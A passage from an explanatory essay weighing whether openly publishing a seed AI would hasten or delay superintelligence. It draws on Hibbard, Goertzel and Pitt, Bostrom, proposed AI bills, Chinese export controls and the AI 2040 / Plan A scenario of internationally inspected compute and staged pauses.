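*Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008) took the opposite view. Bill Hibbard, who wrote open-source software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the designers of a superhuman AI would act for all of humanity, much as elected officials act for voters. He expected them to be tempted to serve themselves unless the public could inspect the design. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly as it changed, so he wanted as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws.

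Those arguments are only about safety, but Hibbard's answer to the danger of misuse depends on timing. He expected democratic governments to win an open race because they control the most technology and might have years or even decades to respond after AI reached human level. He thought a new AI, like a child, would need time to learn from the world. But modern systems learn from data in months, and people can copy a trained one much faster. In Davidson's simple model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes about a year.

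*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) defended the open approach of OpenCog, its authors' own project. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and pointed out that outsiders can seize a secret project and members can defect from it. They also cited the open-source programming maxim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They didn't claim to have proved their case, and accepted that terrorists might turn the code into something dangerous.

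Bostrom argues that people who can examine a system to make it safer can also make it more capable, so openness may speed up both kinds of work. Safety work could gain more from outside critics, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. But safety researchers are likely to share much of their work anyway, in which case a general move towards openness would add more to capability research and leave safety further behind.

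Goertzel and Pitt also wanted advanced AI "sooner not later", before there was so much computing infrastructure that people with little concern for ethics could build it by brute force. That is a reason to want it early, but it isn't evidence that open development would bring it early. They also wanted the first stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved. A project that publishes its seed AI's code can go slowly with its own copy, but it can't make everyone who downloads the code do the same.

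In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel argues that nobody can enforce a pause if powerful AI can run on ordinary, scattered computers, because nobody can check that everyone has stopped. He also argues that a shared network of AIs should improve faster as more people and machines join it. Goertzel is building such a network to run an AI system called Hyperon, so he has a stake in the argument.

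He doesn't recommend simply publishing a model's weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards and run a private copy. He wants most of the system's value to come from the network, so that a copy would be much weaker on its own. He admits that a state might rebuild enough of the network to overcome this weakness, and that a group making a biological weapon might need an advantage only in biology.

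On timing, Goertzel largely agrees with Bostrom that widespread development leaves little room for a pause. They disagree about whether a closed race would leave any. The leading systems of 2026 still depend on large data centres, which governments can find and inspect, so for now a pause looks more enforceable than Goertzel assumes.

### What a government could still stop

A government can order a closed project to stop training and lock up its weights. If the project has already published them, the order doesn't affect the copies other people have. The government could still stop companies from hosting the system and restrict the supply of chips, which might slow development considerably. But it would have to monitor every large computing cluster, including those in other countries, instead of a few companies.

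Some proposals would limit the speed of self-improvement. According to Nolan, Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If superintelligence were four model generations away, the longer wait would add about eight to twelve months in total, and Anthropic's version about eight weeks. The rule works only while the developer controls the model, because people outside the law's reach could start building the next one the day the model was published.

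*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That might prevent a seed AI from spreading, but its developer could keep improving it in private. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could delay a singularity even in a closed race.

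Neither is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to seven months. At that pace, before most of the measures took effect, people could download a system better than any that existed when the act passed. Özcan and colleagues also think governance lags behind capabilities.

China's October 2026 draft export controls cover 23 AI technologies but exempt anything already public through open-source releases or papers, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption is realistic, because China can't take back files that people abroad already have. With it, the controls would do little to slow foreign work on a seed AI that a Chinese company had already published.

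A much longer delay is possible if governments act together. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps, pausing to work on safety in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts.

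People all over the world could use these AIs, but the AIs would stay in the monitored data centres. Publishing the weights would undermine the plan, because each side might be running a secret project on the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors never found. The forecasters calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

A published seed AI would give the secret project a much better start. By the square-root rule, a system that would reach superintelligence in 12 months on a quarter of the world's research compute would take about four years on 1.5%. One country's hidden chips would be a smaller share than that, so the project would need longer. But publication would shorten the time for which either side could trust the deal. Open research on better algorithms would also let a university's computers train a dangerous AI sooner, and inspections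 could no longer work after that point.

An agreement like this may be unlikely, but it could affect the date more than anything one company does. If a release eliminated a 5% chance of a ten-year delay, the expected date would come six months sooner. Eliminating the 30% chance of a company's six-month pause would bring it only 1.8 months sooner.

### Whether a release would make governments act sooner

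A release could also make a deliberate slowdown more likely. Officials may not know what a secret seed AI can do, and a public release might alarm them into restricting AI research before another project reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, because a government can see when and where to step in. He expects openness about science and code to make it less likely, because it spreads the work across countries, leaves less for any one government to seize and may encourage a culture among researchers that is hostile to state control. Releasing a seed AI's code would reveal its capabilities and spread the code at the same time, so a government might notice the danger just as it lost the chance to seize the only copy.

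A demonstration could give the same warning without releasing the system. In Plan A, the American government acts after several "Mythos moments", a reference to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public. So unless the alternative is complete secrecy, the possibility that a release would provoke regulation is a weak reason to expect the release to delay a singularity.

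Goertzel and Pitt doubted that even a dramatic demonstration would lead to an effective ban. They thought some countries would continue development for the economic benefits, and that a failed ban would slow development somewhat and move it to "rogue nations". They wrote in 2012, when AI research seldom needed a giant data centre, which is much easier to find than a team of programmers.

Any pause would also have to include the developers of open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* is a forum essay about forecasts that leave out open-source AI. In replies to it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that models a year behind the frontier would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion. But if the leading companies stopped for a year and open developers carried on, those models could catch up.

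### Why Bostrom gave the date less weight

Bostrom was less concerned about a change in the date than about the leader losing the chance to pause. One reason is that he expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on speed, which may not be true of publishing a working seed AI. His other reason, which applies to any release, is that a pause lets the leader test controls on the actual system, and earlier work may not be able to replace that testing. Losing a six-month pause could therefore be worse than a singularity that comes six months earlier, which takes away six months of general preparation.

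Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on whose interests count. Suppose superintelligence would end ageing and disease. At the present death rate, about 0.5% of the people now alive would die during a six-month pause, before they could benefit. If only the interests of people now alive count, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of human extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

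If all future generations count equally, a six-month pause loses very little. Six months is one part in two million of the life of a civilisation that could last a million years, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the pause. Getting superintelligence early might still be valuable if it could prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom weighs this benefit against the lost time to prepare and considers the value of speed uncertain for people who take this long view.

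People who care only about the present generation therefore have a stronger reason to want an early date, but they might still want the leader to be able to pause if they thought six months of safety work would reduce the risk by more than half a percentage point. They might also worry about who would benefit. Bostrom notes that a tighter race makes it more likely that many people will share the benefits, and that whether a person gets any share of an enormously rich future may matter far more to them than how large that share is.
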